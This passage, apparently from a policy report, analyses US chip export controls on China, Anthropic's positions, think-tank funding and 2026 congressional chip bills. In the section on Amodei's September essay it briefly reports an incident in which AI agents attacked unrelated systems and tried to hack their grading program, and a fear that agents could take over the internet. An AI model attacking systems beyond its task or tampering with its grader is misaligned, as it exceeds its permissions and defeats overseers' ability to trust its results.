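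BIS has since met part of the chip request with its November rule on rented computing power. The help with distillation and exports would directly benefit Anthropic's business, which doesn't make either a bad policy but does mean that Anthropic has both security and commercial reasons to support them. It is more surprising that the paper doesn't request safety testing, since it argues that a lead would make safety rules easier to pass. Anthropic had put government testing ahead of chip controls in March 2025, and it returned to the subject in June 2026 with a detailed proposal for compulsory testing. The omission therefore probably reflects a choice about how to address an audience concerned with China more than a change of mind.

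Anthropic also supports talks on AI safety with Chinese experts "when possible", and acknowledges that more and more researchers in China worry about the risks. It expects such talks to go best when the United States has a large lead, because the lead brings influence. In the paper, it asks for a great deal of government action on chips, but it names no forum, subject or timetable for the talks and does not include them among its three requests.

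### January 2025 and May 2026 compared

| | Amodei's essay, January 2025 | Anthropic's paper, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When very powerful AI arrives | most likely 2026–2027 | by 2028 |
| Better outcome | only the US and its allies have it, at least for a time | American models are 12–24 months ahead |
| Worse outcome | both countries have it, and China may pull ahead militarily | Chinese models are a few months behind and in wider use |
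| How China keeps up | talented engineers, chips bought legally or smuggled | talented engineers, smuggled and rented chips, distillation |
| Purpose of the lead | preventing military dominance | security, rules for AI and world market share |

In both documents, chips determine which of two futures comes about, and in the better one the United States is well ahead. The size of the lead hardly changed between them; Amodei was already speaking of one to two years in 2025. Both documents also stress that the dispute is with the Chinese government, not Chinese researchers, though by 2026 Anthropic was describing some of those researchers' work as industrial espionage.

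Anthropic's stated purpose for export controls changed the most. In 2025, Amodei said the goal was to prevent military dominance. In Anthropic's good scenario from 2026, Chinese companies have lost nearly all their foreign customers. Anthropic explains this partly by saying that supplying other countries' data centers brings influence, but the aim is much broader than the earlier one and harder to distinguish from ordinary commercial rivalry.

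Amodei's forecast moved back by about a year. In the op-ed with Pottinger, Amodei (2025) expected AI smarter than Nobel Prize winners by 2027. In June 2026 he wrote that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", his phrase for the same thing, was likely if current trends lasted another year or two, meaning mid-2027 to mid-2028. A one-year delay over about a year and a half is modest for a forecast like this, but each year of delay gives Chinese chipmakers more time to catch up.

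### The June and September essays

The June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, makes the chip controls part of a larger plan. Amodei compares AI to nuclear weapons, and a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. He proposes an alliance of democracies that would share chips and chipmaking equipment, defend one another and deny the technology to adversaries. He endorses two chip bills, MATCH and OVERWATCH, as a first step. *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, published by The Decoder, calls this Cold War logic.

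That description fits the supply chain but omits that Amodei wants the alliance to grow until, ideally, it includes the whole world. Members would have to give up AI-powered repression. China's government is unlikely to accept that condition, so in practice the alliance would exclude China for as long as its government rules as it does now.

On September 12, 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable. In January, he had called a substantial slowdown of AI untenable. He now wrote that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer. He was also alarmed by an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to its task and tried to hack the program grading it. He feared that in 6 to 12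 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet.

His plan has three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators continuous access like that of employees. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast they advance, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting the evaluators, but the limits on speed depend on other companies and governments.

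Amodei continued to call for restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, warning that a Chinese lead would be gravely dangerous, but accepted that a global slowdown would need China's cooperation, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes his prediction that his measures, if well executed, would significantly widen the American lead over the next three to five years. In early 2025 he had expected the critical period to come by 2030 at the latest. It could now last until 2031, by which time Huawei would be making the equivalent of more than 12 million H100s a year in Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for China.

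The September essay includes a plan for American companies to spend time on safety, which the May paper lacked. But the timelines are hard to reconcile. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. Chhabra had estimated the American lead at six to nine months. If American companies took an extra year and Chinese companies carried on at full speed, the Chinese companies would end up several months ahead. The controls might widen the lead enough to prevent that, but only over three to five years, and Amodei is worried about the next six to twelve months.

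Anthropic's account of distillation could partly solve this problem. If Chinese companies make much of their progress by copying American models, they will also slow down when there is less to copy. That could make a longer American slowdown safe, at least until Chinese companies catch up and have to advance on their own. Otherwise, Amodei needs either a much shorter slowdown or an agreement with Beijing sooner than he seems to expect one.

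He also needs the American government to agree. The day after the essay appeared, Trump played down calls to slow AI development, saying that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". Anthropic had argued in May that governments hesitate to regulate when a rival is close, but Trump saw no reason to slow down even though he thought the United States was leading.

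## Think tanks, funders and fellowships

The chip controls were more than two years old when Amodei and Pottinger wrote their op-ed. Researchers at Georgetown University had been making a technical case for restricting China's chip supply since 2019, and most of their money came from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. The organization gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and has close links to effective altruism.

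Several journalists accuse people paid by AI safety funders of steering American policy on China. The public record shows fairly well who funded whom and who took which job, but it is much harder to tell whether any of this caused the export controls.

### Saif Khan's path from Georgetown to the White House

The Georgetown researchers worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank that opened in 2019 with a $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy. Muehlhauser (2019) announced the grant in *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank* and introduced the director, Jason Matheny, who had run the American intelligence agencies' research organization. Saif Khan, an intellectual property lawyer with two physics degrees, became one of CSET's semiconductor specialists.

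The earliest work in CSET's list of Saif Khan's publications is a December 2019 memo on the chokepoints through which the United States and its allies could limit China's access to chipmaking technology. In another paper, he argued that democracies should want China to stay reliant on them for the best chips. Jensen Huang makes a similar argument, but he wants China to keep buying American technology, whereas Khan wanted democracies to be able to decide what China could buy.

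In July 2020 Khan and a colleague, Carrick Flynn, presented a plan to a Commerce Department advisory committee. Export Compliance Daily (2020) reports that they wanted the United States and its allies to stop China from getting the equipment and software needed to make advanced chips. If that worked, the allies would allow exports of finished chips to China, but only for civilian uses. Both men said Washington should act only with its allies.

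In his March 2021 testimony to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *Advancing Effective U.S. Policy for Strategic Competition with China*, Khan (2021) again asked for joint controls on chipmaking equipment, but gave them only half a sentence. He gave much more space to working with allies, attracting foreign scientists and subsidizing American chip factories. He also wanted the United States to look for ways to work with China on AI, to build confidence and "avoid races to the bottom".

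He then worked on semiconductor and AI policy at the White House National Security Council and served as the Commerce Secretary's principal adviser on AI, according to IFP's biography, *Saif Khan*. He also advised the House Select Committee on the CCP. The biography gives no dates for the White House job and does not mention the October 2022 rule, so it does not show what part he played in writing the rule.

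The rule only partly matches Khan's earlier proposals. It restricted both chips and chipmaking equipment, which he had identified as the places to apply pressure. But BIS issued it before Japan and the Netherlands had agreed to join, and it kept the H100 from civilian as well as military buyers in China. If Khan helped write the rule, either he had changed his mind or other officials had overruled him on two important points.

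Khan is now a fellow at IFP, which lists both of its late-2025 reports on selling chips to China under his name. The estimate that the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China therefore comes from someone who had argued for controls since 2019 and worked for the administration that imposed them. His background is a reason to check the estimate, and IFP shows enough of its calculations for others to check it.

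### RAND and the other think tanks

Matheny left CSET to oversee technology and national security policy in the Biden White House, then became chief executive of RAND, a large research organization that does much of its work for the government. He told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls", according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

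This is the most direct claim of influence over chip policy from inside these organizations. BIS tightened the controls that same month, banning the H800, so Matheny probably meant that revision, not the original rule. "Informed" could mean anything from supplying a number to drafting a clause, and chief executives tend to tell their staff that their work matters. Still, he had recently worked in the White House and was in a good position to know.

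The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) made the estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips that the Institute for Progress (IFP) used in its calculations. CNAS says it takes no institutional positions, so its researchers can argue for controls under their own names. IFP began with other subjects. In *Institute for Progress*, Open Philanthropy describes its first grant to IFP, in October 2021, as support for work in areas such as immigration and scientific research.

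Newer groups appeared in 2023, after ChatGPT had made AI a major political subject. Matsakis (2023) reports in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* that some wanted tighter chip restrictions on China. IAPS started with support from Rethink Priorities, an effective altruist think tank that had received $2.7 million from Open Philanthropy for work on AI governance.

Another new group, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), planned to become a major influence on AI policy. Its co-founder, Eric Gastfriend, had co-founded an effective altruism group at Harvard. He told Matsakis that he was paying for ARI entirely himself, but Kindora's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund* lists it among the groups that Open Philanthropy's political arm has since supported. Open Philanthropy also gave $3 million over two years to the similarly named Center for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit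 that works on AI policy and education.

### What Open Philanthropy paid for

The table lists grants to the think tanks most involved in chip policy, taken from the records of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, the couple's foundation. It leaves out money for other subjects, such as a $10 million gift to RAND for research on biological threats.

| Recipient | Date | Amount | Purpose | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
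| CSET | January 2019 | $55,000,000 over five years | launch | Open Philanthropy |
| CSET | January 2021 | $8,000,000 | general support | Open Philanthropy |
| CSET | August 2021 | $38,920,000 over three years | general support | Good Ventures |
| CNAS | October 2020 | $116,744 | AI and security projects | Open Philanthropy |
| CNAS | July 2022 | $5,149,398 over three years | AI policy | Good Ventures |
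| CNAS | after July 2022 | $8,324,325 over three years | AI policy | Good Ventures |
| IFP | October 2021 | $2,215,000 over 18 months | immigration, science and other policy | Open Philanthropy |
| IFP | 2023 | $9,341,660 over three years | general support | Open Philanthropy |
| RAND | April 2023 | $5,500,000 | policy training, research fund | Open Philanthropy |
| RAND | October 2023 | $10,500,000 | training, research, China studies center | Open Philanthropy |
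| RAND | April 2024 | $2,500,000 | training, research fund | Good Ventures |
| RAND | 2024 | $5,000,000 | emerging technology | Open Philanthropy |
| RAND | after July 2024 | $6,000,000 | Technology and Security Policy Center | Open Philanthropy |
| RAND | May 2025 | $2,500,000 | training, research, China studies center | Good Ventures |
| IAPS | April 2025 | $11,510,081 over two years | general support | Good Ventures |

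These grants total about $171 million, three-fifths of which went to CSET. Most of the grants funded AI policy work in general, and the records do not show how much went to work on export controls.

Before October 2022, when the controls were introduced, Open Philanthropy's grants to these think tanks came to $109 million, 93% of which went to CSET. CNAS got its first large grant only three months before the rule. If Open Philanthropy's money influenced the original controls, it did so almost entirely through CSET. The grants to RAND and IAPS all came later, so they could have affected only what followed, including the campaign to keep and enforce the controls.

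CSET had other funders. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* records a $2 million grant in November 2019 for work on AI and cybersecurity. But CSET calls Open Philanthropy its main funder and puts its total funding for 2019 to 2025 at more than $100 million. A CSET spokesperson told Politico that the center decides independently what to study and recommend.

### Horizon's fellows

The Horizon Institute for Public Service pays people with technical knowledge to work in government offices and think tanks. A 1970 US law lets nonprofits cover such salaries. Remco Zwetsloot, who had worked at CSET and commented on Khan's testimony, co-founded Horizon in 2022. Open Philanthropy gave nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows, and Good Ventures gave another $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner.

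By the Examiner's count, Horizon has placed nine fellows with Republican members of Congress and six with Democrats. It has also placed fellows in federal departments and the White House. At least two fellows worked on export controls. Horizon's profiles describe one at the House Foreign Affairs Committee "supporting export controls" and another at BIS studying whether the controls could reduce risks from AI combined with biology. Both received offers to stay in government.

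The evidence in a third case is only suggestive. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, had a Horizon fellow in his office before August 2025, when he introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American buyers priority for advanced chips. The Examiner asked his office whether the fellow had helped shape the bill and got no answer. While the fellow was there, Banks's office also wrote letters with Elizabeth Warren's office about Nvidia's dealings with China. Many Republicans with no Horizon fellow hold similar views on China, so a fellow's presence is weak evidence of where the bill came from.

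Horizon says it takes no policy positions and that the host office decides what each fellow works on. Zwetsloot also denies that Horizon screens applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. Politico found an August 2022 document from Open Philanthropy stating that the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. It also welcomed ideological diversity and required no particular worldview. The wording suggests that the founders at least initially hoped to attract people who agreed with them, but it does not show that they turned others away.

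The Examiner quotes Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, calling it a conflict of interest for the AI industry to place staff in Congress. He said this to Politico in 2023 about AI regulation, and it applies less well to export controls, because most of the industry opposes them. David Skaggs, a former congressman who long chaired the board of the House's ethics office, made a more modest demand for full disclosure of who backs the fellows. That is reasonable even if no fellow ever changed a bill, because voters and colleagues can better judge a staffer's advice if they know who pays the salary.

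### The claim that the network wrote the controls

Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) made the network famous, but the article is about AI regulation. The critics it quotes feared that a focus on human extinction would distract Congress from present harms, such as biased systems. They also thought that a proposal to license AI developers would protect large companies, including Anthropic. The article describes Anthropic's ties to Open Philanthropy's funders and staff. Open Philanthropy replied that licensing rules would burden the largest developers most and that money did not motivate it or the people it funds.

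Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (February 2024) applies the charge to chips. It argues that the October 2022 controls "gave every indication of being carefully directed" by CSET, because people who had written there about holding back Chinese AI were now senior White House officials. Its author, Jacob Davis, developed the case in *DeepSeek vs Deep State* (2025), which names Khan, Matheny and Ben Buchanan, a founding CSET fellow who went to the White House. It also names Emily Weinstein and Will Hunt, who were senior advisers at the Commerce Department when Davis wrote.

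The argument runs:

1. Open Philanthropy paid for CSET.
2. CSET researchers argued for using export controls to hold back Chinese AI.
3. Several of them took jobs in the offices responsible for such controls.
4. The government then imposed controls.
5. Therefore the CSET group was their main author.

Grant records, publications and job titles support the first four steps. The fifth is an inference, and Davis presents it as one. He writes that the controls "seem" to have come from this group and calls its members "apparent" architects. A draft, an email or an official's account of who proposed what would make the inference stronger. Some of Davis's evidence is very weak. For example, he suspects that the group has more people in government than anyone can see, partly because a federal advisory board does not list its personnel on its website.

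There is better evidence for a different policy, President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. In a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), its senior Republican, Ted Cruz, cites a Politico report that RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts for the order. The letter is a partisan attack that treats the order as a censorship plan, but Matheny had acknowledged that RAND helped with the order. A RAND spokesperson described this help as initial recommendations. Davis offers no comparable account of the chip controls.

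### Other reasons for the controls

Washington was already restricting China's access to chip technology before Khan published his first memo. In *Export Control Loopholes*, Ball told a House subcommittee that in July 2019 President Trump persuaded the Dutch government to block sales of the most advanced lithography machines to Chinese companies. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra traces the dispute back further, saying "the shot was fired" when the first Trump administration acted against the Chinese telecommunications companies ZTE and Huawei.

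Alan Estevez, a former defense official who ran BIS when it issued the 2022 rule, explains the controls in military terms. In The Wire China's *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work*, he says that AI will drive future military operations and that American forces should never have to enter a fair fight. He sees the Biden controls as a continuation of Trump's and credits Pottinger's work on lithography. He doesn't mention the danger of losing control of AI, which is what worries most effective altruists who work on the subject.

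His superiors gave similar reasons. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* quotes Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, saying in September 2022 that the United States needed "as large a lead as possible" in technologies such as AI. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* also points to Chinese policies that turn commercial advances in chips and AI to military use. The Pentagon did not need CSET's help to see China as a military rival, though officials might still have borrowed these arguments from think tanks.

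Congress was also pushing for chip controls. In August 2021, former national security officials urged senators to keep advanced chipmaking equipment from China, and members of both parties seemed to agree, according to Export Compliance Daily's *More Export Controls, CFIUS Resources Needed to Counter China* (2021). Some officials also worked on the policy under successive presidents, including Liza Tobin, who was China director at the National Security Council under both Trump and Biden. In The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), she objects that Washington has since helped China get through its shortage of advanced chips while it works toward self-sufficiency.

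The rule's timing gives the critics one good piece of circumstantial evidence. BIS issued it nearly two months before ChatGPT appeared. In the Council on Foreign Relations discussion *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, Sebastian Mallaby points out that people at the leading AI companies already believed that more data and compute would keep making models stronger, but that this was not widely accepted outside those companies. Military rivalry explains why officials wanted to hold China back, but not why they concentrated on the chips used to train AI when most people had not yet heard of a large language model.

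CSET had been publishing that idea for years. In its early work on AI chips, it argued that modern AI depends on enormous amounts of computation, and Buchanan described compute as one of three essential ingredients, along with data and algorithms. So CSET probably influenced which technologies the government restricted, and perhaps how soon. But the United States would probably have restricted China's chip supply even without CSET, given what Trump had already done and what Congress wanted.

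### Whether CSET was hawkish

Open Philanthropy made its first grant to CSET in the hope that better-informed national security officials would be more careful, and did not set out to fund a campaign against China. In *Georgetown University*, its explanation of the grant, it wrote that these officials are often too focused on technological superiority, and that "single-minded pursuit" of it could make accidents and arms races much more likely. Open Philanthropy also gave CNAS $101,187 for a group of American, Russian, Chinese and European experts to look for ways to prevent military AI from starting a conflict, according to its *Center for a New American Security*. That was less than 1% of its grants to CNAS.

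Effective altruists have argued about the result on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. One participant remembered CSET as a calming influence whose early research showed that Chinese AI was less advanced than many people in Washington believed. Effective altruists supported the work, the participant said, because they feared that exaggerated reports would speed up an arms race. Another replied that export controls are a central example of hawkishness, because their main purpose is to beat China in AI.

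The first participant then said that some supporters liked export controls because they slowed China without directly speeding up American AI, as a large increase in American spending would. This difference matters to anyone who wants AI to develop more slowly, though chips that China cannot buy may go to American companies instead. It probably matters less to officials in Beijing, who see the restrictions but not the motives of the people who proposed them.

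In a separate discussion of Davis's first article, one commenter accepted that CSET had contributed a lot to the October 2022 controls and that the controls had raised tensions, but rejected Davis's claims that the controls had devastated supply chains and failed to limit Chinese AI. Even within the movement, some people accept the charge of influence but disagree about whether the influence did harm.

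Both descriptions of CSET can be accurate, because its work was never a single campaign. Khan's work on chips was fairly hawkish, although he wanted to limit side effects and cooperate with China on safety. CSET's research on China's weaknesses made the threat look smaller. Jack Corrigan, another CSET analyst, warned in December 2024 that the government was relying too heavily on AI systems that need enormous amounts of compute. Davis acknowledges Corrigan's dissent but dismisses it as too late and as CSET hedging its bets.

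Helen Toner supports export controls but resists alarm about China. She worked at Open Philanthropy, studied Chinese AI while living in Beijing and helped to found CSET. She later became known for voting, as an OpenAI board member, to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive. In January 2025, after DeepSeek released R1, she told Goldman (2025, *OpenAI ex–board member Helen Toner says revoking ban on Nvidia AI chip*) that DeepSeek was a "fast follower" and had not overtaken American companies. She rejected the comparison with Sputnik, the 1957 Soviet satellite that shocked the United States.

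Toner had "mixed feelings" about the controls and called it an open question whether they were wise, but she thought lifting them would be a "huge victory" for China. In her view, the United States had already alerted Beijing to the importance of chips and given companies everywhere a reason to avoid American components. Ending the controls would not undo that, so she wanted the government to make them work. Amodei published his essay on DeepSeek the same day and reached a similar conclusion about policy, but he made a far stronger claim than Toner by calling the controls existentially important.

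Her argument is strongest on Beijing, as China's refusal of most H200s in 2026 suggests. It is weaker on the costs to American suppliers, because companies have a reason to avoid American components for as long as the controls last. Some of the cost therefore recurs every year, and someone who shares her doubts could reasonably decide that the controls are no longer worth it.

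## The fight over chip bills in Congress

The Commerce Department wrote most of the chip controls and can change them. In January 2026 it opened the way for H200 sales without asking Congress, and IAPS warned that no law prevents the department from doing the same for more powerful chips. Anthropic and its allies have tried to limit that discretion through legislation, which a president cannot undo alone.

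Few bills get a floor vote of their own, so supporters of chip bills try to attach them to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. But a handful of leaders negotiate the final text in private and can drop any provision, as they did with a chip bill in 2025.

### The GAIN AI Act

Senator Jim Banks's GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers offer their advanced chips to American customers before selling them to Chinese ones. Under the bill, if Nvidia had 1,000 chips and American companies wanted all of them, it could not sell any to China.

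The bill's effect would have depended on whether chips were scarce. In a shortage, it would have come close to a ban, without officials ever having to decide whether a particular sale was dangerous. It would have blocked no sales if American companies already had all the chips they wanted. It was also an odd bill for people who want AI to develop more slowly, because each chip it kept from China would have gone to an American data center.

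Nvidia stood to make as much as $50 billion from AI chip sales to China over the following year. It fought the bill by telling Washington that the idea came from "AI doomers", people who think AI could destroy humanity, and by linking them to effective altruism and the political left. This unusual tactic surprised Republicans who supported the bill, which Banks had been promoting on Steve Bannon's podcast as an "America First" measure.

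The label had some basis, because a funder close to effective altruism pays for several think tanks that argue for controls. But it explains very little about Banks, and where an idea came from doesn't affect whether American buyers should get chips first.

David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, had a more serious argument. He thought the United States would win in AI if most of the world used American technology, and that a complete ban would hand the Chinese market to Huawei, which could use the revenue to compete everywhere else. In Reinsch's terms, this is the doves' case, and Beijing's refusal of most H200s has since weakened it.

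*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia lobbied, with the White House's backing, to remove the GAIN AI Act from the defense bill. The final text left the act out. White House opposition might have been enough to keep it out without Nvidia's campaign, so the outcome doesn't show that the "doomer" label persuaded anyone. Part of the act's approach, protecting American buyers, appeared in the conditions that BIS attached to H200 sales in January 2026.

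### Chhabra's testimony for Anthropic

While congressional leaders were settling the 2025 defense bill, Tarun Chhabra presented Anthropic's case to a Senate Foreign Relations subcommittee. He had worked on technology policy in the Biden White House before joining the company, but his written statement of December 2, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, criticizes the Biden administration for acting too slowly and timidly to protect the American lead. It also praises the first Trump administration for keeping chipmaking equipment from China.

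Chhabra argues for concentrating on chips by ruling out the alternatives. A country needs energy, talent and compute to lead in AI. China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as the United States, and keeps far more power in reserve. It also trains many more scientists and engineers. It is well behind only in compute, which is also what Washington can most easily withhold. He called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap.

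The logic is sound, but one of the numbers looks too high. Chhabra said that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones, and that American companies probably made about a hundred times as many. Multiplying those figures gives an American advantage of roughly 400-fold in new computing power. IFP estimated a 31-fold advantage for 2026, and the Huawei figure that Anthropic itself published five months later implies about 25-fold. The multiplication is crude, since most chips are not the best of their kind, but that could hardly explain a more than tenfold difference between the estimates.

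He also responded to the administration's hope of getting Chinese developers "addicted" to American chips. He said Beijing wants other countries to depend on China without depending on anyone itself, so it will buy American chips only until it can replace them. His forecast was better than McGuire's or IFP's.

Chhabra recommended that the United States keep denying China Blackwell chips and anything close to them, including the H200. He said future Americans would otherwise see the decision to sell them the way they see China's admission to the World Trade Organization, which he considers a historic mistake. He also recommended closing the gaps in American and allied controls on chipmaking equipment. Within weeks, Trump announced that he would allow H200 sales. Both recommendations reappeared in the bills of 2026, although the one on chips was weaker.

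### What the 2026 bills would require

The AI OVERWATCH Act, which Banks champions in the Senate, would bar sales of chips as powerful as the Blackwell line to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. For other advanced chips, the Commerce Department would have to notify Congress before granting a license, and Congress would have 30 days to block it. Curi (2026), in *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips*, describes the 18 months as the review period, cut from two years. Faisal's later account, which has a ban and a separate review, is more plausible because reviewing a license application would not take 18 months.

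The review would give Congress little power to block a sale. Under a 1983 Supreme Court ruling, Congress can overturn an executive decision only by passing a measure that the president can veto. Blocking a sale the president supported would therefore take a two-thirds vote in both chambers within 30 days. Members would still learn about large sales in time to object publicly, but an administration that wanted to allow H200 sales could do so.

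The 18-month bar is stronger. Blackwell exports already face a presumption of denial, so the bar would change little at first. It would protect against a change of policy, such as approval of the B30A, the cut-down Blackwell chip in IFP's scenarios, but whether it covers a chip like that depends on the final text. If Trump signs the bill around the end of 2026, the bar could end in mid-2028, about when Anthropic expects AI to become transformative and when the bill's supporters think the bar matters most.

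A provision backed by Senator Dave McCormick also extends the act to Chinese companies that use advanced chips remotely in foreign data centers. BIS's November rule already restricts such use. A statute would keep a later administration from quietly lifting that restriction, as happened with the diffusion rule when officials stopped enforcing it.

The Chip Security Act, which deals with smuggling, would have the Commerce Department require exporters to track advanced chips after they leave the United States. As drafted, exporters could do this through data center inspections, company statements or signals from the chips themselves, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026).

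The signals rely on the speed of light. A trusted server sends a chip a message and times the reply. Light travels about 200 kilometers through optical fiber in a millisecond, so if a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the round trip is at most 2,000 kilometers. The chip must therefore be within 1,000 kilometers of Singapore, which rules out mainland China. A chip that has been moved to Shenzhen will reply too slowly, or not at all if the smuggler keeps it from replying. The method gives investigators an early warning but does not recover the chip.

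The other two methods are easier to defeat. Smugglers can show inspectors dummy servers, as prosecutors allege happened in the Super Micro case, or forge the paperwork. If the department let exporters rely on statements alone, the law would add little to what honest companies already do.

The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing in China of chipmaking equipment from ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan, and would give allied governments 150 days to bring their own export controls into line. An earlier draft banned servicing of the restricted tools outright. After negotiations, a company such as ASML would instead need American permission to service them. The machines need regular maintenance and parts, so a servicing ban would affect the tools China already owns as well as those it hopes to buy. ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

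The MATCH Act may be the most important of the three bills for the argument over whether chip bans backfire, because the bans help Huawei if Chinese factories can get the equipment to meet the extra demand. Supporting the other two bills without it risks helping China's chip industry grow. But the act would mostly hurt Dutch and Japanese companies, and their governments might cooperate less readily in future if Washington forces them.

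### The coalition behind the bills

Each bill resembles an earlier proposal from safety-aligned think tanks. IAPS wanted protection against Blackwell sales, the *Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook* recommended security features that would help detect smuggling, and IFP wanted to stop sales of a type of lithography machine that China can still buy. Anthropic supports all three bills. Given the similarities, the think tanks probably had some influence, but Congress had been discussing chipmaking equipment and smuggling for years, and people with no interest in AI safety were discussing the same ideas.

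Conservative groups supported the bills because of rivalry with China. In August 2026, American Compass, the Foundation for American Innovation and Heritage Action wrote to the House's Republican leaders, urging them to pass the "urgently needed bills" (Chalfant, 2026, *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs*). Heritage Action is the lobbying arm of the Heritage Foundation, one of the best-known conservative institutions in Washington, so its involvement makes the coalition hard to dismiss as a project of effective altruists.

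Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, supports all three bills too, largely because she thinks Nvidia has put profit ahead of national security. At a hearing on December 3, she also called for limits on AI development in general, then said that people who disagreed could still agree on keeping American AI away from the Chinese military. The committee's Republican chair, Tim Scott, said at the same hearing that somebody will win the race to control machine intelligence. Both statements are in Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*.

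Warren had described fairly accurately how the coalition works. Its members agree on the rule and leave aside its purpose. That has been a good way to collect votes, but it has a drawback for the safety advocates, because the main provisions of the three bills don't require American developers to test their models, slow down or do anything else with the lead that the controls are meant to protect. The buffer argument depends on a second law that does. Anthropic would have to find votes for that law among colleagues of Scott, who told the hearing that sitting out the race was not an option.

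### Anthropic leaves its trade association

Anthropic belonged to the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a Washington trade association whose members include Google, OpenAI and Nvidia. At the start of September 2026, ITI wrote to the Armed Services committees of both chambers, asking them to remove the three bills from the defense bill. ITI argued that the three bills would weaken American dominance in global markets, and called the 18-month period in the OVERWATCH Act "an eternity".

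On September 8 Curi reported that Anthropic was leaving ITI over the group's efforts to block the bills. An ITI spokesperson confirmed this, saying Anthropic had left because of the "broad consensus position of the ITI membership" that the bills should not advance in the NDAA. ITI said its members agreed the bills "undermine the American tech stack", and that its letter showed widespread support for that view among technology companies and other businesses.

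Neither side disputes that Anthropic supported the bills, that ITI opposed them, or that Anthropic did not want to keep paying for lobbying against its own position. ITI's claim of consensus is weak evidence of how much each member cared about the bills, and Nvidia had far more at stake in them than most. The claim does not show that Google or OpenAI campaigned against the bills, only that neither was willing to break with the association publicly, as Anthropic was. Anthropic's willingness to do so does not establish its motives, because the company competes with Chinese developers and does not sell chips.

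### The industry's arguments and its lobbying

ITI's complaint about 18 months has some merit. Nvidia brings out new chips quickly, and Blackwell is already one generation ahead of the H200. By mid-2028 Blackwell would be old, and a law that still kept it from China would be restricting technology that American developers had largely replaced. The reply is that a developer with enough old chips can still train a dangerous model. This will convince supporters who care about a fixed level of danger. Those who care mainly about the American lead have less reason to be convinced, and they could accept a limit that rises as American chips improve.

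The industry's objection to tracking is less convincing. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Chip Security Act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the act, told *MIT Technology Review* in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the company could meet them. Newsroom America, which relays the interview, notes that the representatives never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to questions about it.

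Nvidia's own products are better evidence that tracking is feasible than Foster's memory of a private conversation. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers and could indicate which country the chips are in. On November 30, 2026, it expanded its export compliance programs, as Bangura (2026) reported in *Nvidia announces new national security compliance programs*. It will require foreign companies that specialize in renting out AI chips to install Fleet Intelligence, which can track processors for American government audits. Nvidia cannot easily argue that tracking is infeasible while requiring it of these customers. Calling it "untested" is still fair, because software that works for a cooperative customer may not work against a smuggler who wants to disable it.

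Other opponents objected to attaching the chip bills to the annual defense bill. Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman from Kansas, argued that Congress should pass the defense bill without chip provisions that would harm the American AI chip industry (Tiahrt (2026), *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*). The procedural objection is reasonable whatever one thinks of the chip bills. The House Foreign Affairs Committee debated and approved versions of all three, but members voting on a defense bill of more than a trillion dollars would be deciding mostly on matters other than export licenses.

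Beijing also objected, denouncing the bills as a threat to global supply chains when senators moved to add them in July 2026, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026).

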